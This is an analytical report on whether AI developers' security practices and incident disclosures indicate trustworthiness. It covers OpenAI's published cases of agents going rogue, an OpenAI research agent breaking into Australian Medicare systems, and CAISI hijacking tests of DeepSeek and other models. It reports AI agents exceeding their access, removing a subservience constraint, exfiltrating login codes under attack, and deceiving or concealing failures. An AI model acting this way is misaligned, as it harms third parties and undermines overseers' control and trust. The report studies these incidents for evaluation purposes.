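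The contest could already supply some of the data, since it graded whether agents hid attacks from users. Researchers could count how often each model obeyed the attacker but then told the user what it had done, which would measure honesty in the same runs that measure security. A firm would much rather have an agent that reports having paid a thief than one that hides the payment.

Scorecards that rate whole companies are difficult to use as evidence of whether good security predicts trustworthy AI. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded developers in 2025 on six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing, but did not grade security separately. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave security its own score. A correlation between that score and the others would be hard to interpret, because the same people assign all the scores, mostly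 from documents that the companies choose to publish. A company that publishes a lot will tend to score well in every area.

### Incident reports as evidence of character

OpenAI has given outsiders an unusual amount of evidence about how it reports failures. In September 2026 it published six cases of agents misbehaving, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By October 16 the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini,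 2026).

Nineteen published cases could mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other companies' or that OpenAI is more candid. The number of published cases depends on three things:

published cases = incidents × share the company notices × share it publishes

A careful company with 40 incidents might notice half of them and publish 95% of those, which makes 19 published incidents. A careless company with 190 incidents might notice a fifth of them and publish half of those, which also makes 19. A third company might have 500 incidents and publish none.

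Hospitals have the same problem. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led teams recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses felt more able to report them. Ranking the units by recorded errors would have put some of the best-led ones near the bottom.

To tell whether a company reports many incidents because it is candid or because it is careless, someone has to count incidents without relying on the company. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could work here. If a company has found 20 incidents, outsiders have separately found 10, and 5 are on both lists, then the company found half of the outsiders' incidents. It therefore seems to notice about half of all its incidents, and the total is probably around 40. This assumes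 that the two searches are independent. But big incidents are easier for both sides to find, so the true total would probably be higher.

The best evidence of a company's character is how it handles cases it could have kept quiet. Hugging Face had already announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not easily have denied it. OpenAI's September reports included one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", which no outside victim was likely to report. Publishing that case is better evidence of candour, although a company might also publish a batch of minor cases to draw attention away from a serious one.

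Security can also be an excuse for withholding information. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes how the security profession came to distrust secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble even if the enemy steals it, which means only the key has to be secret. The paper accepts that hiding a design can slow an attacker down, but objects to relying on secrecy because it also keeps out the people who would find the flaws and get them fixed.

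An AI company's passwords and the weights of its closed models are keys in Kerckhoffs's sense, but data on how late the payment agent pays small suppliers is not. A company that cites security when it refuses data to someone studying unfairness should have to explain which attack the data would make easier. Otherwise, a strong security team could make the company harder to check on everything else.

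Security professionals customarily warn whoever has to fix a flaw before publishing it. This custom also gives outsiders a standard for judging whether a company has been slow to respond.

### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into a government website for Medicare statistics. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and other outlets, reports that the model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the site's public form for downloading reports, without an account or password. The model reached four Australian government systems in all.

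*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI and the Australian government agreed that there was no evidence the agent had seen anyone's personal records. When the story broke in late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, but OpenAI did not confirm this in its account and investigators were still looking into it, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

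The case doesn't fit neatly into either category in Lin and colleagues' distinction between safety and security. It was a safety failure for OpenAI, because nobody there intended the harm, but a break-in for Australia. Lin and colleagues include hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders among their adversaries, but not an AI agent doing research.

OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the break-in. Albanese said this took "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI says it found the activity in mid-August, while it was reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. If so, about 58 days of the delay were due to poor monitoring, and only the other 26, when OpenAI knew and Australia didn't, are evidence about the company's character, specifically its candour.

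OpenAI says it wanted to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It finally told Australia in a five-paragraph email, signed "Best", to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the breach.

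The Australian side was also slow. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. Services Australia took until September 15 to tell the country's signals intelligence agency, and until September 22 to contact OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays and worry in Canberra.

On the other hand, Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI. A company determined to hide it might have stayed silent and hoped that nobody would connect a few odd requests in June with an AI agent. This suggests that OpenAI was willing to report a serious failure but put finishing its own investigation ahead of telling the victim. A customer of the payment agent's vendor might reasonably expect the vendor to do the same, and should write a notification deadline into the contract, such as 72 hours after the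 vendor discovers a breach.

This is still weak evidence about failures without a victim who can complain. A company that promptly reports break-ins may report no unfairness because it never looks for it.

### US tests of Chinese models

The American government has used security tests to reach broader judgments about foreign AI. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party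 narratives as the American models did.

In one hijacking test, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out a user's login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This gap gave a firm choosing a model for its payment agent in 2025 good reason to avoid R1.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, drew a larger conclusion from the results, saying they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that treated security and political bias as one problem, describing Chinese models as easier to subvert and more likely to push party narratives.

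An agent that obeys an attacker has broken its developer's rules, but a model that repeats party narratives may be following them. If DeepSeek trained its models to follow the official line, the censorship is evidence that it can get a model to follow a rule, even though the rule is a bad one. When CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. A buyer who tested it only in English would have missed most of this problem, and a hijacking test would not have detected it at all.

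Security results also don't divide clearly by country. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe included models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, but attackers hijacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, the least robust model came from NVIDIA, another American company, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did rather well.

The official comparisons also tested models under somewhat different conditions. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, while the American models in the security tests had their developers' extra safeguards switched on. This comparison is fair for a firm that plans to download GLM-5.2, since the firm wouldn't get such safeguards either. It is a less fair measure of how well Z.ai trains models, and CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

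CAISI doesn't always publish security results. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered ability and censorship, and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost, but neither included a hijacking rate. The reason may be innocent, such as a lack of time, but without those rates readers can't tell whether Chinese models as a group have become harder to hijack. CAISI's comparisons would be much more useful if it ran the same security tests on every model it evaluated, including American ones, and always published the results.

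In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. They compared the spread of these models to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which the United States later paid billions of dollars to remove. If they are right about evaluations, a good score on a hijacking test can't establish that a Chinese model is trustworthy. Nor is a bad score evidence enough that the model was designed to serve Beijing, since ordinary carelessness by its developer would also explain the result.

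*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that when researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to write an application for a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. A test of resistance to hijacking could miss this problem, because no attacker sends the model anything in this case. The result doesn't show whether anyone at Alibaba intended it, because a model might learn such behaviour from its training data.

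American models also have problems of this kind. Transluce found that Claude treats some named users differently from others, though it didn't test the quality of Claude's code. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that Chinese agents have learned to deceive, get around restrictions and conceal failure, much as American ones have.

A firm can test for unequal treatment directly, whatever country the model comes from. It could give the payment agent the same 500 invoices under several company names, including an American defence contractor's, and compare the errors under each name.
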